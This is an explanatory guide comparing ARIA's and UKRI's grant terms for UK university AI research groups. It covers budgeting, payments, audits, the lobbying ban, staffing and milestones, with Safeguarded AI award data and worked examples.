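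Applicants to UKRI can budget for specific costs of the security checks that "trusted research" rules require on international collaborations. According to UKRI, some universities have paid for these checks from their own funds because they weren't sure they could charge UKRI for them. AI groups with overseas partners should include these costs in their applications, because UKRI won't normally raise a grant later to cover a cost the applicant forgot.

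### Equipment

UKRI has paid 80% of equipment costs since April 2025, with some exceptions. At the same time, it raised the threshold at which an item counts as equipment from £10,000 to £25,000. A £20,000 workstation now goes under "other costs", which makes it easier for a group to change its mind about buying one.

UKRI normally expects universities to provide laptops for staff they already employ. It will pay for one if the university hires someone to work only on the grant, or if the research needs a more powerful machine than usual.

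ARIA may pay the whole cost of an item if its useful life roughly matches the project, but only a proportion if it will last much longer. Suppose the battery group wants a £40,000 server for a two-year project. If ARIA expects the server to last five years, it might pay two-fifths of the price, or £16,000, whereas UKRI would pay £32,000. If the group can show that the server will be obsolete in two years, ARIA might pay the full £40,000. The group's budget should therefore explain how quickly AI hardware becomes obsolete.

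An equipment purchase must also be listed as capital spending in ARIA's funding letter, or the university can't claim it. The university keeps the equipment at the end under clause 17.2 of ARIA's May 2025 agreement with the University of Cambridge for a climate project, which uses version 1.7 of the template. Under UKRI's terms, a university must tell UKRI if it no longer needs an item during the grant, and UKRI may then have the item sold and keep the proceeds. After the grant ends, the university can use the equipment without asking UKRI. UKRI must approve any equipment purchase in the last six months of the grant, which stops groups from spending leftover money on hardware they will barely use for the project.

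### Inflation

UKRI adds an allowance for inflation in advance, and the university covers the difference if costs rise faster. UKRI has raised the allowance from 0.81% to 2.48% a year. ARIA pays actual costs, so a university can claim for whatever pay rises and price increases occur. ARIA asks applicants to start their budgets from the Bank of England's inflation forecast and adjust for risks in their own field.

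If a researcher costs £100,000 in the first year and pay then rises by 5% a year, the researcher costs £315,250 over three years. With UKRI's allowance, the budget would be about £307,500. UKRI would pay 80% of that, or £246,000, which is 78% of the actual cost.

ARIA would pay the full £315,250, but only if the grant was large enough. Clause 4.1 of version 1.7 limits ARIA's payments to the maximum sum in the funding letter. If the university had budgeted for pay rises of 3%, it would be about £6,200 short and would need to save money elsewhere or persuade ARIA to increase the grant. The maximum also includes any tax due, so if a university found it owed VAT on the grant, which is unlikely, it would have to pay the tax out of the same sum.

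### How the money arrives

Under ARIA's standard terms, the university pays costs first and then claims them back, usually every quarter. It sends an invoice through ARIA's online portal, with a receipt, supplier's invoice or other evidence for every item above £100.

Under the Cambridge agreement, the university must submit each claim by the 15th working day after the quarter ends. ARIA pays within 30 days of approving a claim, but the agreement sets no deadline for approval. For the quarter from April to June 2026, the deadline for the claim would have been 21 July. If the university had claimed that day and ARIA had approved the claim the same day, the money could have arrived as late as 20 August, more than four and a half months after any spending on 1 April.

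If the battery group spent its £600,000 evenly over two years, the university would be owed about £117,000, including overheads, just before that August payment arrived. ARIA may agree to pay monthly, which would reduce the peak to about £67,000. A large university can probably manage either sum. A smaller one with several ARIA projects should ask for monthly payments before it signs.

Subcontractors can widen the gap. Clause 4.8 of version 1.7 requires the university to pay a subcontractor's valid invoices within 30 days, and clause 4.9 may require it to pay some sooner. Version 1.6 has neither clause. Version 1.7's clauses protect start-ups and other small companies, but the university has to supply the cash. If a company invoiced it for £40,000 in early April, the university would have to pay by early May and might not get the money from ARIA until August.

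UKRI pays on a schedule that it issues once the university has accepted the grant, without waiting for a claim before each payment. Within three months of the end of the grant, the university submits a final statement of what it spent, and UKRI compares this with what it has already paid. For directly incurred costs, UKRI pays 80% of actual spending. If the battery group spent only £50,000 of the £60,000 it budgeted for travel, computing and similar costs, UKRI would pay £40,000 instead of £48,000. If the group spent more than its budget, the university would have to cover the excess.

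For estates and indirect costs, UKRI instead pays the amount in the original estimate if the grant runs for its full term. The university doesn't have to prove its actual costs, such as heating the group's offices. But it must reduce these charges if it never fills a research post used to calculate them, or if a researcher leaves more than six months before the post's funding ends and the university doesn't find a suitable replacement.

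UKRI can change its payment schedule if it tells the university in advance, and such a change may affect the value of the grant.

### Records and audits

ARIA checks evidence throughout a project, while UKRI relies more on the university's own records. UKRI's terms require directly incurred staff who work on more than one activity to complete timesheets covering all their working hours, including time on other projects and annual leave. The university must approve the timesheets within two months. If the battery group budgeted for 50% of a software engineer's time but the engineer spent only 40% on the project, the university can charge only 40%.

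UKRI audits universities to check these records. The most research-intensive universities can expect a review about every three years, in which auditors examine a sample of grants. UKRI has found several cases in which universities lacked the records to support their staff costs. It can also ask for an independently audited statement of a particular grant, but doesn't routinely require one.

Under clause 8.1 of the Cambridge agreement, a university with a grant of more than £500,000 must send ARIA a certificate from an independent accountant every year and at the end of the project. The battery group would need one if it received £600,000 under TRAC but not if it received £438,000 at the flat rate, although avoiding an audit would hardly be worth losing £162,000. In version 1.6 of the template, which is older, ARIA required a certificate every year for grants of any size, so a group with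 a small grant on that version has more paperwork.

The accountant has to confirm that the university's claims meet ARIA's rules on eligible costs, and may also test a sample of its partners' spending. The university can include the accountant's fee in the project budget.

Universities may be able to negotiate the requirement for an independent accountant's certificate. In the Southern Cross University agreement, ARIA accepts a certificate from a qualified accountant "within your organisation" instead, although the agreement's other changes mostly suited ARIA. A UK university with a strong internal audit team could reasonably ask for the same concession. The change is in clause 8.1 itself, so a university comparing agreements needs to read the conditions as well as the list of amendments in the funding letter.

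### Financial penalties

If a university doesn't submit its final expenditure statement within three months of the end of a UKRI grant, UKRI will recover 20% of the spending, or about £96,000 on a fully spent grant of £480,000. After six months, UKRI will recover everything it has paid. The university has 60 days to appeal. It can avoid the penalty by asking for more time before the deadline, but UKRI expects an exceptional reason.

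If a university leaves a cost out of its final statement to UKRI, it has 60 days after the final payment to ask for a correction, but it must repay anything it overclaimed, however long ago the error occurred.

If any of a university's TRAC rates is wrong by more than 10%, UKRI may apply a penalty of at least "75% of the non-compliant rate" to the university's future applications until it fixes the problem. The wording doesn't make clear whether the university would lose 75% of the rate or keep 75% of it. For a university that charges £60,000 a year in indirect costs for each researcher, the minimum penalty would be £45,000 under the first reading and £15,000 under the second.

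ARIA has no fixed scale of penalties, but under clause 4.5 of version 1.7 it can refuse to pay a claim that is late, incomplete or incorrect. If the battery group missed one quarterly deadline, it could lose about £75,000, though ARIA could still choose to pay. The group would have eight such deadlines in two years, while UKRI's large penalty depends on a single deadline at the end.

Under clause 22.3 of the Cambridge agreement, ARIA can demand the whole grant back if it ends the agreement because of bribery or fraud, or because a court has found the grant to be an unlawful subsidy.

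### Spending early and moving money

Research groups often want to advertise posts or order equipment before a project officially begins. UKRI allows spending from the date it issues the grant agreement or the start date of the grant, whichever comes first. If it issued the agreement in June for a September start, the group could advertise a job in June and charge the cost to the grant.

ARIA is less flexible and won't normally pay for anything the university bought or committed to buy before the project's official start date, even if both sides have already signed the agreement. For example, a group couldn't claim for a server it ordered in August for a project starting in September, even if the server arrived in October. ARIA can agree to exceptions in writing. It can also issue a letter of intent that provides money before the main agreement, and the version 1.6 template has an optional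 paragraph that counts this money as part of the grant. A group that needs to recruit quickly would benefit from asking for a letter of intent.

During the project, UKRI lets a university move money between most directly incurred costs without asking permission. If the battery group saved £10,000 on travel, it could spend the money on cloud computing, as long as this served the project's aims. It couldn't do the same with savings from the equipment heading, or use the estates budget to hire a programmer.

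ARIA's standard conditions have no equivalent rule on moving money between budget headings. Before signing, ARIA asks for a detailed monthly breakdown of costs, and the agreement defines eligible spending partly by what the funding letter allows. A small switch from travel to computing would probably cause no trouble. ARIA could question a larger one when it checked the claim, after the university had already spent the money, so it is safer for the university to get ARIA's written agreement first.

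### Travel and events

Both funders limit travel costs. ARIA allows premium economy on flights of more than ten hours but won't pay for business class, whereas UKRI normally pays only for economy. ARIA usually limits hotels to £200 a night in London and £110 elsewhere in the UK, and dinner to £30. It will pay for up to two alcoholic drinks per person at a meal, while UKRI pays for none.

ARIA must approve in advance any workshop venue and catering costs above £7,000. It may approve up to £10,000 if the organisers can justify the location, quality or timing.

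### Lobbying and AI governance research

Clause 5.2 of ARIA's Standard Grant Agreement bars universities from claiming the cost of paid lobbying by their own staff or an outside firm, including "attempting to influence legislative or regulatory action". The 2026 guidance repeats the ban and extends it to paying staff or consultants to influence policy. ARIA also does not pay for political activities.

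This matters most to groups that study AI governance, because advice to governments is often one of their main results. Suppose a group studies how regulators could use machine-checked proofs to approve AI systems. It can claim the cost of research comparing approval methods, but not the cost of staff time spent asking members of Parliament to amend a bill. If the energy regulator consulted on rules for AI in the electricity grid, a response from the group that recommended requiring proofs would also appear to fall under the ban, since it would be an attempt to influence regulation. The same would apply to such a response from the battery group, even though its research is purely technical.

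The clause makes no exception for public consultations or for evidence requested by a parliamentary committee. It isn't limited to the UK either, so it would presumably cover work to change the European Union's AI rules. ARIA may well not object to a researcher answering a committee's factual questions, but a university that relied on this would risk ARIA refusing the cost.

The lobbying ban applies only to what a university claims from ARIA, so researchers can still lobby with other money. If a governance researcher spent five days on a consultation response, the university could pay for those days from its own funds and leave them and their overheads out of the claim. The group would need to record its time carefully, even though ARIA, unlike UKRI, has no timesheet rule.

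Neither UKRI's standard terms nor its guidance on them contains an equivalent ban. UKRI requires universities to spend a grant in line with the grant's purpose and expects researchers to share results with the people who might use them. A governance group that included briefings for regulators in its application could therefore normally charge for the time spent on them. A research council could still add a restriction to a particular grant, so the group should check for special conditions.

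ARIA has a good reason for its rule against claiming lobbying costs, since few taxpayers would want a public agency to pay people to lobby the government. But the wording of clause 5.2 also covers useful technical advice that regulators have asked for. A group that expects to give such advice should ask ARIA to add an exception in paragraph 5 of the funding letter, where it would override the clause. An informal email would give weaker protection, because the clause bars these claims "in any circumstance".

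## Staff, students and senior academics' time

Universities lead most of the research projects in Safeguarded AI, but companies and non-profits have received most of the money traceable in ARIA's registers. Both ARIA and UKRI pay for academics' time and for postdoctoral researchers (postdocs). ARIA will also pay doctoral students' stipends and fees, which UKRI generally excludes from research grants. The two funders also respond differently when someone leaves or takes long leave.

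### University teams in Safeguarded AI

ARIA split the original TA1 into four parts. TA1.1 covers mathematical theory, TA1.2 the software that implements it, TA1.3 that software's user interface, and TA1.4 the connections with law, politics and society.

University researchers led 16 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA listed in August 2026. Oxford had three, University College London (UCL) and Tallinn University of Technology had two each, and Birmingham, Bristol, Edinburgh, Kent, Manchester, Pisa, Southampton, Sussex and York had one each. Both UCL projects, the Edinburgh project and one of Oxford's had already closed. Independent researchers led two of the six projects outside universities.

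TA3 tried out the methods in fields such as energy and medicine. It had nine teams, two of them at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's award registers don't give technical areas, but its *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) and *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) show nine Safeguarded AI awards between December 2024 and February 2025, including two to Oxford, so these are very probably the TA3 teams. Universities won five of the nine awards and 59% of the money.

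In TA1.4, ARIA chose six teams, two of them at universities. Warwick is studying how to combine different people's preferences about AI safety, and Birmingham is working on privacy-preserving ways to verify that an AI system is safe. The call (ARIA, 2024) offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months. Judging by the recipients and dates in the registers, the two universities received about £1.7 million of the £3.1 million ARIA awarded.

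The table lists the university awards ARIA signed between October 2024 and September 2025, with the technical area where it can be inferred from the dates and recipients.

| University | Likely area | Award | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick | TA1.4 | £1,150,801 | 16 |
| Oxford | TA3 | £769,154 | 15 |
| UCL | Unclear | £759,728 | 21 |
| Birmingham | TA3 | £623,522 | 15 |
| Birmingham | TA1.4 | £583,279 | 17 |
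| Exeter | TA3 | £504,257 | 15 |
| Oxford | TA3 | £499,999 | 15 |
| York | TA3 | £460,329 | 15 |
| Edinburgh | Unclear | £283,061 | 36 |
| UCL | Unclear | £259,273 | 12 |

These ten university awards total £5.9 million. Over the same 12 months, ARIA signed 19 Safeguarded AI awards with companies and non-profits, worth £18.5 million, not counting a one-month letter of intent to HASH. Universities therefore won about a third of the awards and 24% of the money. The sums include VAT where it applies, which may slightly exaggerate the companies' share.

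Software accounts for much of the difference. ARIA set aside £14.2 million for teams of software developers to build TA1.2 and TA1.3. In summer 2025, it awarded just under £4 million to the company Obsidian Systems, and £3.2 million and £3 million to two other companies, Ink & Switch and HASH. No university won a Safeguarded AI award even half as large as HASH's.

Universities' share of the whole programme could be quite different from 24%. ARIA probably signed most of the theory awards before October 2024, and including them would raise the share. The eight cybersecurity projects ARIA has since announced are worth £22 million, almost as much as all the awards in those 12 months, so they could raise or lower the share a lot.

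Companies have so far gained more from extensions than universities have. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) records an extra £886,268 and 19 months for a Birmingham grant whose original value matches the university's TA3 award. The company HASH received an extra £5.7 million on a contract whose original value matches its TA3 award.

The length of the awards matters as much for staffing as their size. Eight of the ten university awards lasted 17 months or less, whereas EPSRC's standard grants in mathematics last at least three years. A group with a 15-month grant could offer a new postdoc little more than a year's work, and less if recruitment took a few months.

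### Who can lead a project

ARIA accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations. It prefers applicants to have their employer's consent before they apply but doesn't require it until the parties agree the funding. A postdoc could therefore find out whether ARIA wants a project before asking the head of department to host it. The university could still refuse, and the postdoc would then have to take the project elsewhere or give it up.

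UKRI awards a grant to a university and assigns it to a "grant holder", who leads the research and manages the project. If the university wants to replace that person, UKRI checks that the successor meets its eligibility criteria and has the expertise and experience to finish the work. Whether a postdoc can lead a UKRI project depends on the call's eligibility criteria, which are worth checking before starting an application.

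The funders also differ over where people can work. ARIA requires more than half the staff time and costs of most projects to be in the UK. It allows exceptions and seems to grant them in practice, since it has theory teams in Pisa and Tallinn. UKRI lets research staff on a grant, but not project leads, work permanently from overseas if the project and the university's policies allow it. For example, a battery group could use a UKRI grant to hire a proof specialist who lives in Estonia, but the university couldn't charge UKRI for that person's share of the cost of its buildings.

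For recruits who move to the UK, UKRI allows a university to charge visa fees and the immigration health surcharge to the grant if the person spends at least half their contracted time on it. UKRI doesn't add money to the grant to cover these fees, and it doesn't pay for family members' visas. Some researchers on ARIA awards can apply for a Global Talent visa because ARIA is an endorsed funder.

### Buying a senior academic's time

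UKRI will fund a project lead for up to 1,650 hours a year (37.5 hours a week for 44 weeks), which it counts as a full-time salary. Leads can say they will work longer, but the university can't charge for the extra hours. The university also can't charge for hours that another public research grant already covers.

In principle, a professor could spend four days a week, or 1,320 hours a year, on a UKRI project. If the professor costs the university £100,000 a year, that time costs £80,000 a year. UKRI would pay £64,000 of this. ARIA would pay the full £80,000 if it considered the salary reasonable and the university could show what it had spent.

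The extra £16,000 matters because someone has to take over the professor's teaching. UKRI doesn't let applicants include the cost of a replacement teacher, because it regards this as a teaching cost, but the university can hire one with the money it receives for the professor's salary. With £64,000, it might be able to hire a junior lecturer for most of the year, and with £80,000 for longer. A department with only one expert in machine-checked proof may be unable to find adequate cover, however much it can spend.

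ARIA's current rolling call on cybersecurity may also demand more of an academic's attention. According to ARIA, funded teams will work in eight-week "sprint" cycles, and a central team will try to break each system they verify. A lecturer who teaches heavily in the autumn can catch up on an ordinary UKRI project in the summer, but would struggle to do so on ARIA's timetable. The group would need either a postdoc who could run the work day to day or a lead with very little teaching.

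Postdocs often want to teach, because they need the experience to become lecturers. UKRI lets them spend up to six of their normal working hours a week, on average (16% of a 37.5-hour week), on teaching related to their project, including preparation and marking. ARIA's version 1.6 conditions have no such allowance, and clause 2.2 restricts the grant to the project's activities. A university should therefore assume it must pay for a postdoc's teaching hours itself unless ARIA agrees otherwise.

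### Doctoral students

ARIA will pay a doctoral student's stipend and tuition fees, including for international students, whose fees are usually much higher. The group has to include the student in its application.

A PhD usually lasts longer than a research project. ARIA may agree to fund the whole PhD if the project covers most of it, and it decides this when it reviews the shortlisted applicant's costs. A group with a three-year project would have a good case, because the project covers three-quarters of a four-year PhD, but a 15-month project covers less than a third. Most of the university teams in the table would therefore have struggled to use ARIA's offer, even though it is more generous than UKRI's.

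If ARIA has agreed to fund a whole PhD and then ends the project early, it will keep paying the student until the planned end of the doctorate. The student and supervisor have to adjust the topic, which is sensible because a thesis built around the rest of the team's software may not be feasible without it. If ARIA ended a project after 18 months and the student's stipend and fees were £27,000 a year, it would pay a further £67,500 over the remaining two and a half years.

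This commitment has two gaps. It applies only if ARIA agreed in advance to fund the full PhD, so it doesn't protect a student funded only for the length of the project. It also applies only when ARIA decides to end the project. If the university ends the agreement, perhaps because the supervisor has left, ARIA doesn't promise in its guidance to continue the payments. The university should have both points written into its funding letter before it makes the student an offer.

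UKRI's rules on students look contradictory. Under RGC 4.5 of UKRI's terms, universities must not charge student costs to a research grant and have to use other money. This can include a UKRI training grant, a separate award that pays for doctoral students, if the student holds a UKRI studentship. But RGC 4.4 lets a university move money into the stipend or fees of "an existing studentship post on the grant", and create a new post if UKRI approves.

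The likely explanation is in UKRI's guidance, which describes "associated studentships" attached to particular research projects. UKRI pays 100% of a standard stipend and fee for these, and the usual 80% of the student's other eligible costs, such as travel and equipment. On this reading, RGC 4.5 is the general rule and RGC 4.4 applies to studentships that UKRI has specifically agreed to include. The terms don't explain this, and they override the guidance if the two conflict. A group whose funding call doesn't mention associated studentships should assume it can't have one, and ask the council if in doubt.

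UKRI doesn't pay for a project lead's time supervising students either. But the university could pay a student from the grant for casual work, such as cleaning data on battery faults, if it kept clear records and the work wasn't part of the student's formal training.

Under UKRI's approach, a lecturer relies on two separate decisions. EPSRC might fund the research while the university gives its studentships to other supervisors, or the student might start a year before the grant does. However, the separation would help students if UKRI ended the research grant early, because a student on a training grant would keep their stipend without anyone having to negotiate for it.

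### When a researcher moves

Under clause 22.7 of ARIA's Standard Grant Agreement (version 1.6), a university must tell ARIA promptly if the principal investigator, or any "key researcher" named in the project description, can't or won't continue. The university then has 60 days either to nominate a successor or to agree to transfer the grant to another organisation. If ARIA doesn't approve the successor or the transfer, it can end the agreement with at least 30 days' notice.

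The clause is awkwardly worded for researchers who change jobs. It refers to someone moving "without the desire to continue the research", which could suggest that it doesn't apply to a lecturer who wants to take the project along. ARIA's guidance for applicants more simply requires the university to nominate a successor or agree to a transfer if a lead or key researcher moves.

Naming a postdoc as a key researcher may strengthen the proposal by showing ARIA that the group has the right expertise, but it also gives ARIA a possible reason to end the whole project if the postdoc takes a job at an AI company. A group should probably name only the people it couldn't replace.

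UKRI leaves staffing to the university, which doesn't have to consult UKRI when a postdoc leaves. The university does need UKRI's approval to replace the grant holder or to transfer the grant. A transfer takes at least four months, because the old university has to settle its accounts before the remaining money can move. UKRI won't increase the grant to match higher costs at the new university, which must agree to provide whatever else the project needs.

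Under either system, researchers can take a grant to a new university only if the old one agrees. A lecturer planning a move is better off asking before resigning, while the department still has a reason to help. The old university might prefer to keep the grant and nominate a colleague as the new lead, particularly if the postdocs want to stay.

UKRI awards each fellowship to a named person, so a university can't appoint a successor, and the grant ends automatically if the fellow resigns.

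### Parental and sick leave

UKRI gives universities much clearer protection than ARIA does when staff take leave. If a postdoc paid directly from the grant takes parental or sick leave, UKRI will reimburse the net cost of any leave pay the grant can't cover, which the university claims when the grant ends. Suppose the university pays a postdoc £20,000 during parental leave and recovers £8,000 of statutory pay from the tax authority. UKRI would reimburse up to £12,000 if the postdoc worked only on that grant and the grant had no money left.

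UKRI pays only for leave that falls within the original grant period. If a postdoc's leave started two months before the planned end date, the university could claim for those two months and would have to cover the rest. UKRI may extend the project by the length of the absence, and the university can use money in the grant to hire a substitute. For sick leave, the university can ask for approval to appoint a substitute after three continuous months of absence.

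These protections don't normally cover the project lead. Universities often charge a lecturer's time as a directly allocated cost, and UKRI expects universities to pay for leave for staff charged this way.

The main clauses in version 1.6 of ARIA's agreement don't deal with leave. ARIA accepts costs that relate directly to employing someone, so it might well pay a postdoc's parental leave as an ordinary staff cost. But that money and a substitute's pay would both come out of the same maximum grant as everyone else's salary. The university would need a signed agreement to extend the project.

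If the person on leave is a key researcher, clause 22.7 could also oblige the university to nominate a successor, because someone who is away for nine months is arguably "unable" to continue, at least for a time. ARIA seems very unlikely to end a project on that ground, and a university would have strong reasons to object. A sentence in paragraph 5 of the funding letter would settle the matter by saying that clause 22.7 doesn't apply to temporary leave.

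### A lecturer, two postdocs and a PhD student

Suppose a lecturer in the battery group wants to spend one day a week on a three-year project with two full-time postdocs and a PhD student. The explainable AI call only funds projects of up to two years, so the lecturer's options are an EPSRC standard grant and ARIA.

For illustration, each postdoc costs £55,000 a year, and one day a week of the lecturer's time costs £16,000 a year. Estates and indirect costs are £70,000 a year for each full-time researcher, excluding the student. The student costs £27,000 a year for four years. ARIA accepts the university's full costing and agrees to fund the whole PhD, while the EPSRC grant has no associated studentship.

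| Cost | Total | EPSRC pays | ARIA pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two postdocs | £330,000 | £264,000 | £330,000 |
| Lecturer's time | £48,000 | £38,400 | £48,000 |
| Estates and indirect costs | £462,000 | £369,600 | £462,000 |
| Travel and computing | £30,000 | £24,000 | £30,000 |
| PhD student | £108,000 | £0 | £108,000 |
| **Total** | **£978,000** | **£696,000** | **£978,000** |

The university would have to contribute £282,000 under an EPSRC grant, or £174,000 if a training grant paid for the student. It would not have to contribute anything under an ARIA contract, unless ARIA agreed to fund the student only for the three years of the project. The university would then need £27,000 for the student's final year.

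If one postdoc took nine months' parental leave in the second year, the EPSRC grant would let the lecturer hire a substitute or ask for a nine-month extension, and the university could claim any net leave pay that the grant couldn't cover. Under ARIA's agreement, the lecturer would have to negotiate. ARIA might be just as accommodating, especially if the project was going well, but the university couldn't count on that when deciding whether to offer a substitute a contract.

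A late start by the other postdoc would be harder to fix with EPSRC. UKRI doesn't treat recruitment delays, including visa delays, as "people-related", and extensions for reasons that aren't people-related can't normally total more than six months over the life of the grant. If it took eight months to find someone who could write machine-checked proofs, the group would probably lose two months of that person's work.

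If the lecturer then took a job at another university at the end of the second year, an EPSRC transfer would need to start by the eighth month of that year. With ARIA, the old university would have 60 days after notifying ARIA to choose between naming a successor and transferring the project. The student would need a separate plan in either case, because a training grant belongs to the old university and wouldn't move with the research grant, and ARIA's promise to keep paying doesn't clearly cover a student whose supervisor has left.

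The lecturer's choice also depends on whether ARIA would offer three years of funding. Of the ten university awards in the earlier table, only Edinburgh's lasted that long, and it was worth £283,061, less than a third of what this project needs. If ARIA offered 15 months, the lecturer could still hire the two postdocs but should probably look elsewhere for the student's funding.

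## Milestones, reviews and changes during a project

ARIA reviews each project every quarter and can then change the milestones or budget, or end the work. UKRI usually leaves a group alone to do its research, although since April 2026 it has allowed less extra time when a project falls behind. EPSRC's two new AI labs are closer to ARIA's model, because they must pass an assessment before they get most of their money.

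### Agreeing the milestones

Applicants may have to draft milestones before they know whether ARIA will fund them. In its February 2025 call for TA1.2 and TA1.3, the software side of Safeguarded AI, ARIA asked each applicant for a first draft of quarterly milestones and a staffing plan for the whole project. Successful applicants would then revise the draft with the programme team.

At the start of an ARIA project, the team writes a delivery plan covering how it will manage the work and what could go wrong. ARIA later reviews the project against this plan and the agreed milestones. Smaller or simpler projects may not need a detailed plan or a list of risks, though ARIA's guidance gives no threshold.

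ARIA's agreement with Southern Cross University contains a full set of milestones. The project aims to spray sea salt into clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. Its first milestone, due after six months, is to build early versions of two kinds of spray nozzle and begin testing them. The team can meet this milestone even if the nozzles perform poorly in the tests.

The same agreement has two problems that other universities could avoid. One second-phase milestone is due in month 15, but the team can't start the second phase until ARIA makes a go/no-go decision in month 19. Two other milestones depend on work by the University of Cambridge, which has a separate ARIA grant. The schedule includes this dependency but not how ARIA would treat a delay at Cambridge. A group in Safeguarded AI that needs another team's software should ask for a term that extends its own deadline if the software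 is late.

Under clause 11.2 of version 1.7, ARIA may also publish a project's milestones. It must first let the university ask it to remove confidential details, but ARIA makes the final decision. In version 1.6, ARIA reserved only the right to publish a summary of the agreement. A milestone that names an unproved theorem could give rivals a useful idea, so a mathematics group should raise this with ARIA before signing.

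### The quarterly review

Each quarter, the team marks every milestone in ARIA's online portal as on track, delayed, completed or changed, with evidence if needed. It also describes what it has learned, what it will do next, any difficulties and any changes in the team. It then meets the programme team, which sends written feedback and one of three ratings. ARIA defines them as follows:

- **Green:** progress is exceptional, and the programme team is highly confident that the project will achieve its objectives.
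- **Amber:** progress is credible, and the team has plans for dealing with the known uncertainties.
- **Red:** the project has serious problems and needs substantial changes. It may fail to reach its goals or to find a worthwhile new direction.

ARIA reserves green for projects that are doing better than planned, whereas many organisations use it for any project that is going to plan. ARIA expects many projects to spend much of their time at amber. The university's research office might take four amber ratings in a row as a warning unless the lead academic explains this.

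ARIA estimates that a team will spend two to four hours a quarter on reporting and another hour in the quarterly meeting, or 15 to 25 hours over a 15-month project. Teams also give a one-hour interview each year about the project's wider effects and complete a short questionnaire at the end. The estimate seems realistic for a lecturer with two postdocs, but it is probably too low for a project like Southern Cross's, where the lead university has to collect updates from four partner organisations.

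The Southern Cross agreement also requires the university to report one red, amber or green status for the technical work and another for delivery. This is useful because a single rating might hide that a project's main idea is failing when the work is on time and within budget.

Clause 7.1 requires the university to tell ARIA as soon as reasonably practicable about any actual or potential failure to meet its obligations, so a team shouldn't wait for the quarterly update to report one. A milestone the university expects to miss probably counts as such a failure. Under clause 7.2, ARIA staff may visit the researchers, on agreed dates, to assess their progress.

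ARIA's staff may use generative AI tools during a funded project, for example to identify risks or suggest technical points. A staff member must review anything the tools produce, and a person makes the final decisions.

### What ARIA can do after a review

Clause 6.2 gives ARIA five options after a review, and it can combine some of them:

- let the project continue as planned
- increase or decrease the grant for the remaining period
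- redefine the milestones
- require remedial work to improve the project
- end the agreement.

For example, if the battery group missed a deadline for an important proof, ARIA could let the group carry on, pay for another postdoc, replace the theorem with an easier one, or require the group to work with a team that had solved a similar problem. If the proof no longer seemed achievable and the rest of the project depended on it, ARIA could end the grant.

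ARIA must take into account anything the university says during the review, but clause 6.2 doesn't tie ARIA's decision to the project's rating. A project rated amber could receive more money, and one rated green could lose some if the programme's priorities had changed. It therefore helps for the university to put its case in writing during the review, particularly if it expects a cut. New milestones, like other changes to the project, need a signed variation.

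If the university disagrees with ARIA's decision, clause 23 requires the project's lead representative and ARIA's grant manager to try to settle the dispute. In the Southern Cross agreement, the grant manager is the programme director, so the university would first have to complain to the person most likely to have made the decision. If they can't agree within 15 working days, more senior people from each side meet. ARIA's senior contact in the Southern Cross agreement is its chief product officer. Nobody from outside the two organisations takes part at either stage.

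### The 12-month decision in TA1.2 and TA1.3

In the February 2025 call, ARIA expected to divide the £14.2 million between three and six teams. It planned to award money for the full length of each project, but with a go/no-go decision after the first 12 months.

| | TA1.2: software for the theory | TA1.3: user interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 27 months | 30 months |
| Test at 12 months | Has the team worked out in full what the software must do to implement the modelling language? | Has the team identified, designed and tested a small set of interfaces? |
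| Measure of success over the whole project | Whether the software meets the needs of the theory teams and the original TA2 teams | Reviews by users across the programme |

A TA1.2 team could pass the first test without writing much of the final software. The test was a sensible first check because the software had to implement a mathematical language that other teams were still developing. A team that misunderstood what the mathematicians needed would mostly waste another 15 months of programming.

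The test also made each software team depend on the theory teams. If the mathematicians hadn't settled the language by month 12, even an excellent software team would have struggled to define its requirements in full. The later measure of success had a similar weakness, because it relied partly on the original TA2 teams, and ARIA cancelled the TA2 competition.

ARIA intended the decision to allow for changes of direction as well as closure. Teams that passed could continue and possibly expand, and ARIA would close a project only if it saw no viable way forward. The planned start was June 2025, so the decisions were due around June 2026.

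Companies won the large awards from this call, but a university with a similar agreement would have to choose how long to employ staff before knowing whether the project would continue. A 27-month contract for a postdoc on £55,000 a year would commit it to about £69,000 of salary after the go/no-go decision. If it offered a 12-month contract instead, good candidates might go elsewhere. The university could reduce the problem by asking ARIA to decide three months before the first contracts end.

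### Eight-week cycles for cybersecurity

ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call runs in eight-week cycles, so each team would complete six in the time that a TA1.2 team had before its go/no-go decision. The call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing.

The central "red team" that attacks each verified system can test the proof's assumptions about what an attacker can do, which a proof checker can't. If the proof assumes that nobody can steal an administrator's password, and the red team steals one, the proof is still correct but the system isn't secure. A project team should agree with ARIA beforehand whether such a break would count as a missed milestone.

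Short cycles suit software, because a team can usually finish a working component in eight weeks or find out why it can't. They are harder to apply to a difficult proof. Proof-checking programs let mathematicians mark a step as unproved and carry on, so a team could report how many unproved steps remain. But this count can be a poor measure of progress, because a team might prove 19 of 20 steps in the first month and spend the next two years on the last one.

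### Writing a milestone for a theorem that may be false

A mathematician can promise to try to prove a theorem, but cannot promise that it is true. For example, the battery group might hope to prove that a controller's rules are safe in combination if each is safe alone. It could then check the rules one at a time, which would be much quicker than checking the whole controller. But the theorem might well be false, because two safe rules could overheat the battery if the controller switched rapidly between them.

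The group could write its nine-month milestone in several ways.

| Milestone | If the theorem is true but too hard | If the theorem is false |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the theorem | Missed | Missed, even if the group finds out why |
| Report on progress towards a proof | Met, even if the group did very little | Met, even if the group didn't notice |
| Deliver a machine-checked proof, a counterexample, or a proof for controllers that change rule at most once a minute | Met if the group proves the restricted version | Met if the group finds a counterexample or proves the restricted version |

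The third version is best because each of the three results would be useful to the rest of the programme. It is still a real commitment, since the group would miss the milestone if it produced none of them. ARIA's staff can also check the proof easily by running it through the checker themselves. But running the checker won't show whether the group has written down the right theorem, so another team that plans to use the result should read the formal statement and confirm that it means what the group intended.

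One of Southern Cross's provisional second-phase milestones also allows for uncertainty. By month 27, the team should have a detailed design for at least one new nozzle that is feasible to build. If it doesn't, under ARIA's schedule the team is to return to its existing equipment for further testing. At month 36, the team would compare any new prototype with the existing sprayer and could go ahead with either.

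The battery group's fallback, equivalent to the old sprayer, is to check the whole controller at once. If the theorem failed, the group could go back to this slower method and still deliver verified controllers, perhaps with fewer rules. If the milestone included this fallback, the group would not have to negotiate one just after a disappointing result.

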